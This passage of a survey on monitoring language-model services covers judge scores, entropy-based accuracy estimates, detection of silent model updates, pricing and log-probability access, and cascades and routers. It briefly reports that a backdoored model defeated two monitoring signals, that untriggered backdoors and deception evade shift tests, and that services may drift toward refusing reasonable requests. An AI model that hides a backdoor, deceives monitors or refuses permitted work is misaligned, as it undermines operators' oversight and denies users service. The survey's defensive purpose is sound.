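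Apollo Research chose these cases to illustrate disagreement, and typical results were much better. Opus 4.8 was the best single judge at ranking, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, where 1 would mean the same order. Without extended reasoning, its scores were off by one point on average. But some judges are consistently stricter than others, so a threshold chosen for one model may send far too many or too few cases to reviewers when the operator switches to another. These figures all measure agreement with a reference that language models produced. The researchers checked 100 of the reference scores by hand and agreed with 99, but biases that all the models share could remain.

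### Covering a known blind spot

Operators can still use scores despite these failures. If a blind spot is known and stable, a second signal can cover it, because two scores together can preserve a distinction that each loses alone. The repetition measure detects loops, and a source document lets a judge check factual claims. The second signal doesn't have to be better overall, as long as it responds to failures that the first one misses.

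How much a second signal helps depends on whether the two fail on the same cases. If two monitors each miss half of the bad outputs and their misses are independent, together they miss a quarter. If they miss the same outputs, the second adds only false alarms. Apollo Research found this effect with judges. Averaging scores from different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition removes random variation but not the model's bias. Models from the same developer often made similar errors, with correlations of up to 0.78 among the Claude models. Averaging GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best combinations in the study, gives 6.0 for the production run in the table and 3.7 for the public token. A threshold of 5 would separate the two cases, which GPT-5.5 alone could not do.

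For factual errors, Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on token probabilities and semantic entropy together. Some version of it gave the best result in nearly half of their combinations of model and dataset, but the advantage was not stable across models. For GPT-5.4, methods that needed no training led or tied on six of the seven datasets. The measure that kept degrees of similarity between answers scored 0.75 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries but only 0.47 on GPT-4.1-mini's. An operator who replaces the model therefore has to test the combination of signals again. Training or an adversary can also shift a score on purpose.

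Finding out which failures a score misses requires labelled examples of those failures. The e-CUSUM paper prepared for loops and found only after grading 100 answers that the model more often failed to stop. The backdoored Qwen2.5-72B is a harder case because stated belief, which had been a good second signal for a related model, failed along with token probability. Testing both signals on ordinary deception would not have warned an operator that they would fail here.

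## Can the numbers track quality across a whole service?

A score may show roughly how many answers are wrong even if it can't be used to tell which ones. The operator of a coding assistant might want to know whether accuracy has fallen since last week, or whether the assistant does worse on databases than on web design. To find out, the operator groups the answers by week or topic and estimates each group's accuracy.

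The standard method is to have people grade a random sample. If true accuracy is 70 percent and they grade 400 answers, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points. A scalar monitor can instead use the numbers attached to each answer to predict the probability that it is right, then average these predictions. This costs so little that the operator can include every answer.

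Random errors in the predictions mostly cancel out when averaged. Suppose each prediction is typically off by 30 points, in either direction, and the errors are independent. The average over 400 answers is then off by about 30/√400, or 1.5 points, and the average over 40,000 by about 0.15. Averaging doesn't remove bias. A predictor fitted to easy questions might rate answers to hard ones 10 points too high on average, and its estimate for hard questions will stay 10 points too high whether it covers 400 answers or four million, though the larger group will make it look more precise.

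A monitor can be good at estimating average quality but useless at ranking individual answers, or the reverse. For example, a predictor that scores every answer with its topic's true accuracy estimates each topic perfectly but can't rank the answers within a topic.

### Averaging a judge's verdicts

Judges have the same problem with bias. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a judge that marks each answer right or wrong:

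share marked right = θ q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where θ is the true accuracy, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Take a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. When true accuracy is 70 percent, the judge marks 72 percent of answers right, which looks excellent. When accuracy drops to 50 percent, it still marks 60 percent right. A fall of 20 points looks like a fall of 12, because the judge shrinks every change by a factor of q₁ + q₀ − 1, here 0.6. This factor is called Youden's J.

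An operator who knows q₁ and q₀ can solve the equation for θ. A second correction doesn't require estimating them. People label a random sample of m answers, and the operator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average verdict on all the traffic. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this removes the bias and gives a formula for the remaining variance. For the judge above, with 400 labels and an unlimited number of judged answers, the standard error is 2.0 points. Using the 400 labels alone would give 2.3 points. A judge that correctly classified 95 percent of right answers and 95 percent of wrong ones would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points. The same subtraction can correct predictions based on entropy, but how much this improves on using the labels alone also depends on how good the predictions are.

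### Estimating accuracy from entropy

*Entropy Sentinel*, by Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, is the most thorough test of whether token probabilities can track quality across a whole service. It reduces each answer to 17 numbers. Eleven summarize the answer's token entropies: the mean, standard deviation, maximum and sum, five percentiles, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). The other six come from the probabilities of the chosen tokens: the average, highest and total negative log-probability, the geometric mean and lowest probability, and perplexity.

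A small classifier turns the 17 numbers into a probability that the answer is right. One version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The average of these probabilities over a group of answers estimates the group's accuracy.

The study used nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten mathematics and science benchmarks. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained classifiers on all 385 combinations of one to four benchmarks and tested each classifier on benchmarks outside its training set. Another model graded the answers against reference solutions, and a manual check of 1,000 grades confirmed 99 percent of them.

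The choice of training data mattered most. One good pair was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. With this pair, the estimated accuracies on unseen benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the true ones for eight of the nine models. The median error was 8.7 percentage points, and adding two more benchmarks reduced it only to 8.6. For the worst pair, two hard benchmarks, the error was 25.9 points. A classifier trained only on hard problems sees few right answers, so it has little basis for recognising them on an easier benchmark.

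Changing the type of classifier or the set of statistics mattered much less, moving the median error by three points at most. A simple threshold on one good statistic, such as total entropy, was the most accurate and stable method. If 64 percent of a set of labelled answers are right, the operator sets the threshold at the value that 64 percent of those answers fall below. The estimated accuracy of a new group is then the share of its answers below the threshold.

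A correlation of 0.90 is easier to reach when the benchmarks range from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. A typical error of 8.7 points is too large for an operator who wants to notice a drop from 70 to 65 percent. If the error stays the same from week to week, the operator could still trust the change between weeks more than either estimate, but comparing different benchmarks can't show whether the error is that stable.

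The study also confirms that a statistic's ability to rank single answers does not ensure good estimates for groups. Across model-benchmark pairs, AUROC explained less than 1 percent of the variation in group error with one training set and about 10 percent with another. AUROC is therefore a poor basis for choosing a statistic to track a service.

### Real users' requests

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer. For these, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used WildBench, a collection of real users' prompts in 11 categories such as coding and creative writing. GPT-5.4 Mini rated the replies. They trained a random forest on ten categories to predict the ratings from the 17 statistics, then used it to predict the average rating for the eleventh. The table shows how closely the predicted and actual averages agreed, and how well the predictions identified the four lowest-rated categories.

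| Model | Correlation with judge | 95% interval | AUROC for the four worst categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.37 to 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | −0.28 to 0.80 | 0.82 |
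| Qwen3 4B | 0.22 | −0.44 to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.22 | −0.72 to 0.44 | 0.25 |

The entropy statistics track the judge's scores closely for four models but not for the other five, and nobody knows why. Neither model size nor success on the mathematics and science benchmarks explains the difference. Length doesn't explain the strong results either, since it tracked the scores less closely than the entropy statistics did for all four models. The division may be less sharp than it looks, because each correlation rests on only 11 categories, and the intervals for GPT-OSS and the larger Gemma overlap considerably.

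The classifier in this test predicts ratings given by a judge model, GPT-5.4 Mini. If the judge overrates long or confident replies, a classifier trained on its ratings will learn to do the same, and a high correlation between predictions and ratings will not reveal the problem. The study didn't compare the predictions with people's ratings.

The direction of the relationship also calls for caution. In the four models that tracked the judge, a category's mean entropy correlated with its rating at between +0.78 and +0.94, so the judge gave higher ratings to categories in which the models were less certain. In mathematics and science, high entropy had gone with wrong answers. The positive correlation may arise because a story has many good continuations and is easy for a judge to rate highly, while a program has fewer and its faults are easier to find. If so, the classifier is partly recognising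 the type of request, and could rank categories correctly but miss a decline within one of them, or even score rising uncertainty as an improvement.

### Has the model changed?

Estimates from live traffic can change because the model has changed or because users are asking different questions. Sending the same prompts at regular intervals isolates changes in the model. Customers have reason to check, because a model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine developers they examined published which dated version each general name currently refers to, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluations.

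Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapt the betting tests described earlier to this problem. The old and new models answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each reply from 0 to 1, for toxicity for example. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier prompts, learns to give higher values to ratings typical of the old model. Each new prompt then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

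(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b is the old model's rating, b′ the new model's, and ε the amount of change the operator is willing to tolerate. If the two models behave alike, the difference between the φ terms averages zero and the gambler can't expect to profit. If φ(b) is typically 0.2 and φ(b′) is −0.2, and ε is zero, each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and nine prompts carry it past 20.

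Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. With ε at zero, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80 percent of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts. More heavily altered versions took fewer prompts to detect. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent when both sets of replies came from the same model.

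Any real update changes something, so a tolerance of zero is often too strict. The researchers suggest measuring a harmless change and using its size as the tolerance. For toxicity, they used the difference caused by changing Llama 3's sampling settings. For translation, they used the difference between plain prompts and prompts with worked examples. They then replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and the test raised an alarm in nearly every run after 100 prompts. The alarm marked an improvement, because Aya-23-8B was the better translator. The test detects changes in either direction, so the operator has to look at the ratings to see whether quality rose or fell.

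It is also limited by the prompts and the scoring function. A backdoor that ordinary prompts don't trigger will leave the ratings unchanged. The toxicity ratings came from a classifier that reads the replies, but Richter and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to rate behaviour such as deception.

### Watching a single token

Token probabilities can reveal a change without any scoring function. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and request a one-token reply with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because other customers' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic and successive requests may run on different hardware. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests and measures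 how far the averages differ between two periods. To test whether the difference could be chance, it shuffles the results between the periods many times and counts how often a difference at least as large appears.

One token is enough because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, which changes its token probabilities even on prompts unrelated to the training. On 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, the method had an average AUROC of 0.92. Comparing accuracy on algebra questions scored 0.88, and comparing the text of longer replies scored 0.67. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two methods. Changes made with LoRA adapters were hard for all three methods to detect because they alter the weights much less.

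The researchers then monitored 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, and 34 of them affected open models, whose users might expect the weights to stay fixed. No provider confirmed a particular change. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. In one case the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens.

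In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities. To work without them, they find prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, the system is meant to take the most likely token every time, but such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

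A single prompt isn't enough for a reliable alarm. If the two tokens are equally likely, three requests to an unchanged model will return the same token 25 percent of the time. With five independent prompts, all five will do so only about once in 1,000 checks. The five-prompt version had an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best earlier text-only method cost $67 to reach 0.88. Over 23 days it found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One change matched a public notice that the host Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The other seven have no comparable confirmation.

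These methods can detect changes too small for any user to notice, but they don't measure quality, so an alarm is a reason to run a proper evaluation. They may also miss a fault that affects only part of the traffic. The same paper mentions errors in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An hourly probe would have reached the faulty servers only occasionally, and averaging the results would have diluted any sign of the fault.

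### False drift

A baseline can also become wrong while the answers stay as good as before. The simplest cause is a change in what the software reports. According to its *v1 guide*, vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, now returns log-probabilities from before temperature scaling by default. Temperature controls how random sampling is, and values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.988 and 0.012, with an entropy of 0.07 nats, while the unscaled probabilities have an entropy of 0.33 nats. An operator who had been recording the scaled values would see the recorded entropy rise fivefold at this step after the upgrade, although the model and its choices were the same.

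Changing the temperature itself has subtler effects, because the model samples different tokens, which lead to different continuations. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran Phi-3.5-mini on 500 mathematics problems at four temperatures. The AUROC of total entropy stayed between 0.79 and 0.84, and the best statistics remained the best. This shows only that the scores rank answers about equally well at each temperature. A group estimate also depends on the level of the scores, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend retraining the classifier whenever the serving configuration changes.

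Prompt format and answer format can shift the level just as easily. If a new system prompt makes a model introduce each 20-token answer with 20 tokens of predictable pleasantries, the average entropy might fall from 0.40 to 0.21 nats even though the answer is unchanged. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar format changes in a small manual comparison of Claude versions. Some versions added explanations when asked for code alone, and one wrapped its output in extra metadata. Such changes can break a program that uses the output, even when the share of correct answers stays the same. In the same study, a database function passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change in infrastructure, but a single failure could equally come from random sampling.

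A new model version can also invalidate the correction for a judge's bias. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a shared estimate of the judge's error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (its J was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's) and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. Using separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Operators who replace a model should therefore label some of the new model's answers before comparing it with the old one.

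A new mix of users can move an average even if nothing changes within any group. If requests for code have a mean entropy of 0.2 nats and requests for stories 0.8, a service with 20 percent stories averages 0.32. When stories rise to 40 percent, the average becomes 0.44. Tracking each category separately prevents this false alarm if the categories are stable and requests can be assigned to them with little effort. A new mix can also weaken a trained predictor. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports results averaged over three small models. The AUROC of a trained predictor fell from 0.66 on a broad academic test to 0.55 on trivia, while that of plain log-probability rose from 0.68 to 0.78.

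Xie notes that the policy on refusals can also drift. Shen and colleagues found that refusals tend to have low entropy, so a service that starts refusing reasonable requests may look more certain and therefore better. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing such systems, proposes checking directly by running a fixed set of requests through the old and new versions and recording the share for which the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. A change isn't necessarily a fault, so someone has to inspect the affected requests. The check also misses an answer that changes from right to wrong, because both count as answers.

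## How much does acting on a score save?

The savings depend on what the score costs and what the operator does with the cases it flags. Some scores cost more to produce than the answers themselves. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Suppose GPT-6 Sol answers a million prompts, each with 500 tokens in and 500 out. For each answer, a judge model takes 1,500 input tokens (its instructions, the prompt and the answer) and outputs 200.

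| Item | Cost per million answers |
|---|---|
| The answers themselves | $6,000 |
| Log-probabilities, where available | $0 |
| Stated confidence, ten tokens added to each answer | $100 |
| Nine more samples of each answer | $54,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna as judge | $250 |
| GPT-6 Sol as judge | $5,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge | $25,000 |

The cheapest judge adds about 4 percent to the bill, so cost is a weak reason to avoid reading short answers, but a better reason to avoid frontier judges and repeated sampling. Whether a cheap judge is good enough depends on the task, though Kumar and colleagues found that judges at very different prices were about equally good at checking claims.

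Costs rise quickly when judges reason or process longer inputs. Reasoning for 2,000 tokens before each score raises Astra's bill from $25,000 to $125,000 and Luna's to $1,250. Reading a 100,000-token record of an agent's work costs about $1 with Astra and one cent with Luna, before any surcharge for long inputs. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a newer price page, lists discounts of 30 percent for background requests completed within two hours and 40 percent for those completed within eight, on models that include Luna and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These discounts suit an overnight audit, but not a monitor that has to approve an answer before the user sees it.

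### Who can get the log-probabilities?

The interfaces for many of the models customers are most likely to use no longer expose the top log-probabilities, although Memoli Buffa and Del Corro write that most model-serving interfaces do.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so customers can't get log-probabilities from those two models. In OpenAI's rates for its work and coding products, GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token as GPT-6 Sol, except that cached input is cheaper. An operator could therefore upgrade from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, see no price increase, and lose the log-probabilities that the monitor needs.

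Access to log-probabilities can also fail in part. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives produced server errors. These errors would have stopped a monitor based on entropy, which needs the alternatives, but not one based on perplexity.

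Anthropic offers a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface. According to the documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the corresponding response field empty. Since the request causes no error, a carelessly written monitor could treat the empty field as zero uncertainty and never raise an alarm. The layer also returns only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests.

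Google's newest Gemini models no longer return log-probabilities, a feature Google used to promote. A developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that log-probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models. A reply on Google's forum, apparently from staff, confirmed that Google intentionally removed them from the 3.x models.

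None of the three companies gives a reason in these documents. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says the restriction began with o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model, and guesses that OpenAI wants to hide information. A plausible motive is to make models harder to copy, because a competitor could train on token probabilities, which reveal more about a model than the tokens alone. No provider has confirmed this.

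Hosts of open models often expose more token probabilities. DeepInfra's *log probs* describes an interface that returns up to 20 alternatives per token and can send each token's log-probability as the model writes it. But most of the OpenRouter services that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked don't provide log-probabilities. Customers of a closed reasoning model mostly have to use stated confidence, agreement between samples, answer length or a judge. The model's developer has every probability and can run monitors that its customers can't.

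### From Chow's rule to cascades

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost d, where d is less than 1. If the classifier gives its best guess a probability m of being right, accepting the guess has an expected cost of 1 − m. The classifier should therefore reject whenever

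m < 1 − d

For example, if a misread digit costs a bank $1 and a clerk can read the digit for 10 cents, the machine should send the clerk every digit it reads with less than 90 percent confidence. This rule minimises expected cost if the machine's probabilities are correct and the clerk makes no mistakes.

A cascade replaces the clerk with a larger model, which can also be wrong. Let p_S and p_L be the chances that the small and large models answer a given question correctly, c the price of calling the large model, and L the loss from a wrong answer. Deferring pays if

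p_L − p_S > c / L

Suppose the large model costs 2 cents per question and a wrong answer costs 50 cents. Deferring to the large model is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 4 percentage points. If the small model has a 60 percent chance of being right and the large one 62 percent, the operator should keep the small model's answer, even though it is doubtful. If the chances are 85 and 95 percent, the operator should defer. A rule based only on the small model's confidence would do the opposite. Such a rule is safe only if the large model's advantage is greater on questions that are harder for the small model.

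The small model answers first, and the system computes a score from the log-probabilities or another signal. If the score reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and sends the question to the next model, which may have its own threshold. The system always accepts the last model's answer. When a question is passed on, the user waits for both models and the operator pays for both.

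A router chooses a model before any model has answered. This avoids the cost of generating an answer that the system will discard, but it also means the choice can't take mistakes in the answer into account. Routers usually classify the prompt by subject or estimate its difficulty from its wording, so they use the content of the prompt, though not of the output, whereas a cascade can run on log-probabilities alone.

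### A worked example

For example, a small model might cost 1 per question and be right 80 percent of the time, while a large one costs 20 and is right 95 percent of the time. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol have the same price ratio. If the cascade defers 30 percent of questions to the large model, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 7. A router that sent the same 30 percent directly to the large model would average 6.7.

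If a small model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and a large model 95 percent, deferring a random 30 percent of questions to the large model gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 95, or 84.5 percent. Now suppose a score picks the 30 questions to defer in every hundred, and they include 12 of the small model's 20 errors, a power of 60 percent. The small model keeps 70 questions and gets 62 right. If the large model gets 95 percent of the deferred questions right, it adds 28.5 correct answers, which brings accuracy to 90.5 percent. A score with an AUROC of about 0.76 would catch that many errors if the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width.

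That total is optimistic because questions that are hard for a small model are often hard for a large one too. But the large model makes only five errors per hundred questions, so even if all five are among the 30 deferred questions, it still gets 25 of those right.

| Policy | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 1 | 80.0% |
| Defer 30% at random | 7 | 84.5% |
| Defer 30% by score, all the large model's errors among them | 7 | 87.0% |
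| Defer 30% by score, large model 95% right on them | 7 | 90.5% |
| Large model only | 20 | 95.0% |

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses covariances to explain when a cascade beats a single large model. At a given deferral rate, the gain over random deferral is

Cov(D, E_S) − Cov(D, E_L)

where D is 1 if the system defers a question, and E_S and E_L are 1 if the small or large model gets it wrong. In the example, 12 percent of questions are both deferred and wrong for the small model. Chance alone would give 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, so the first covariance is 6 points. The second is zero in the optimistic case and 3.5 points when all the large model's errors fall among the deferred questions, which leaves a gain of 2.5.

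The paper found that the second term was much smaller than the first in practice, so a first model's ability to recognise its own errors can matter more than its accuracy. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 405B was the best first model despite mediocre results by itself, because it was better at checking its answers.

The cost of computing the score reduces the savings. In the example, a judge that costs 2 per answer raises the average cost from 7 to 9. Sampling the small model ten times instead raises it to 16, which leaves little reason to use a cascade.

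### When the score defers the wrong questions

Even when a score identifies the small model's errors well, using it to decide which questions to defer can send the wrong ones to a larger model. A question may lack information that any model would need, as when a user asks about an attachment that never arrived. The small model may then be right to be uncertain, but the larger model would also fail and would cost more.

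*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) shows that very hard questions have the same problem. It uses the Rasch model, a standard in educational testing, in which the chance of success is σ(θ − d), where θ is ability, d is difficulty and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. If the large model's ability is 2 and the small one's is 0, the large model's chance of success is 46 percentage points higher on a question of difficulty 1. The advantage is only 4 points at difficulty −3, where both models nearly always succeed, and at difficulty 5, where both nearly always fail.

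The paper reports this pattern in real answers from 26 models. Sending the second-hardest fifth of the questions to a stronger model gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending the hardest fifth. A confidence threshold sends the questions with the lowest confidence, so many of them may be questions that neither model answers correctly.

Hard questions also tend to need longer answers, and operators pay by the token. If the deferred answers in the worked example are one and a half times as long as average, the large model costs about 30 for each, and the cascade costs 10 instead of 7. Wang and colleagues show how this can distort benchmarks that reward accuracy for money spent. When the stronger model got the 20 percent of questions with the shortest answers, accuracy was within 1.6 points of what it was when that model got the hardest 20 percent, for 1.5 percent of the price. They argue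 that such a benchmark rewards using the better model where it is cheapest, and they propose pricing every answer at its model's average.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves how shared difficulty reduces the value of a score. Averaged over all deferral rates, a two-model cascade beats random deferral by

a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. A₁ is the AUROC with which the small model's score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and A₂ is the AUROC with which the same score separates the large model's. With the accuracies from the worked example and A₁ = 0.76, the average gain is 4.2 points if the score says nothing about the large model's answers. It falls to 2.9 points if A₂ is also 0.76. If both models were 80 percent accurate and the score predicted their errors equally well, the gain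 would be zero.

A cascade cannot correct errors that the small model makes with high confidence, because those questions never reach the large model. In the worked example, these errors lower accuracy by 8 points, and a better large model would not fix any of them. The studies of cascades and routers here measure only whether answers are correct, not whether they are harmful.

Deferral rates can also change with traffic. If users start asking harder questions and the share scoring below the threshold rises from 30 to 60 percent, the average cost rises from 7 to 13. An operator with a fixed budget then has to lower the threshold or limit deferrals. An adversary might also raise the cost on purpose.

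### What cascades and routers achieve

Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget.

Statistics that need no training did about as well as trained scores. Cascades based on mean token entropy gained 8.2 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 3.9 on the academic test MMLU, the best results on both. On the other three benchmarks, they came within 1.5 points of the best result. Some of the trained scores predicted how much the next model would help, as the deferral rule above requires. One of these, which used a numerical representation of the prompt and response, did best on those three benchmarks but gained only 2.3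 points on MMLU.

Part of the gain comes from mixing two models and would be available without any score. In the worked example, the best single model within a budget of 7 is the small one, which is 80 percent accurate, while deferring at random gives 84.5 percent. Comparisons with a single model therefore overstate the score's contribution.

Wang and colleagues used the stricter baseline, a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same average cost as the router. They tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, and none beat the random choice. Thirteen of the settings were significantly worse, by 1.4 to 10.5 points. The fourteenth, which used vLLM's router, was 1.0 point behind, within the margin of error, and that router had the advantage of being fitted to the researchers' own training data.

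The routers' choices had little to do with how hard the questions were. Most sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model. Many also chose among models that were neither cheap nor accurate enough to be worth using. A router that Wang and colleagues designed to avoid these faults still did no better than chance on the same pair of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96 percent less, so choosing well could add little accuracy. Operators in this position may do best to use the cheaper model for everything.

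These results concern routers, which use only the prompt. A cascade can also use the small model's answer, so it might beat random choice where a router can't, but it still can't gain much when the small model is nearly as good as the large one. Bouchard's pool consists mostly of older models with wider gaps in accuracy, which probably made cascades look more useful than they would be with the best models of late 2026. The router study, from the company Fastino Labs, covered only English benchmark questions, with one answer per model and question. It didn't cover conversations, where switching models also discards cached text.

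*RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers. It found that commercial routers were generally more accurate but much more expensive, and concluded that routers in general underused cheap models.

Using more than two models rarely helps. In 118 of Bouchard's 135 comparisons, allowing a third, fourth or fifth model didn't improve accuracy on new questions, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. When Bouchard simulated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.9 that depended only on the current model's errors, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when scores with the same AUROC also reflected difficulty that the models shared. Wang and colleagues also found that routing between two well-chosen models came within one point of the best larger selection, even with perfect knowledge of difficulty.

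### Judges that escalate when unsure

The same arrangement can make judging cheaper. A small judge grades each answer and states its confidence, and a larger judge takes over when that confidence is low. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this on educational assessments. Compared with using the large model for every decision, the cascade cut costs by 76 percent for Claude models, 49 percent for GPT models and 81 percent for Gemini models, and cut median waiting times by 61, 64 and 82 percent. Each saving depends on the confidence threshold chosen for that model family, and a stricter threshold would improve accuracy but cost more.

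Operators who need a guaranteed level of accuracy can calibrate the threshold on labelled cases. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) reports that Jung and colleagues cut use of the strongest model by up to 82.5 percent this way. The paper's own method also gives the weak model strategies from the strong one, so that the weak model can handle more questions itself.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) decides whether to pass a question to the next model by counting the plausible answers. At each stage, a calibrated procedure builds a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. If the set is {B}, the system accepts B, and if it is {B, D}, the question goes to the next model. A stage errs only when it accepts a single wrong answer, which means its set left out the right one. At the 90 percent setting, this happens on at most 10 percent of the questions the stage receives.

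That guarantee can be weaker than it sounds, because the 10 percent is a share of all questions, not just those the model answers. If the small model accepts only 20 percent of questions, up to half of its answers to them could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on calibration cases that resemble live traffic, as do the alarm thresholds described earlier.

The last stage of a cascade can be a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper, uses separate thresholds for deferring to a larger model and for abstaining, which passes the case to a person. A small statistical model, fitted to 100 labelled cases, converts the language model's raw score into a probability of being right and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. The base model's answer stands if the probability is high and its uncertainty is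 low. Otherwise the case goes to the larger model, and the system abstains if too much uncertainty remains. The separate thresholds let an operator use the larger model freely and still reserve human time for cases that neither model can settle.

### Stopping weak reasoning early

A cascade saves money by avoiding a large model, but confidence can also be used to save tokens within one model. Reasoning models often do better when they attempt a problem many times and return the most common answer, but each attempt may take thousands of tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DeepConf, which stops unpromising attempts early.

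DeepConf measures confidence at each token by

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

with the sum running over the k most likely tokens. The number is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 2.03, and three equal probabilities give 1.10. The method averages this number over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores an attempt by its lowest window.

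For each problem, the model first completes 16 attempts. The strict version of DeepConf sets its confidence threshold so that about a tenth of these attempts stay above it, and the lenient version sets it so that nine tenths do. The system abandons any later attempt as soon as a window's confidence falls below the threshold. Completed attempts vote on the answer, with more weight for confident ones, and sampling stops when one answer has 95 percent of the weight or the total reaches 512 attempts.

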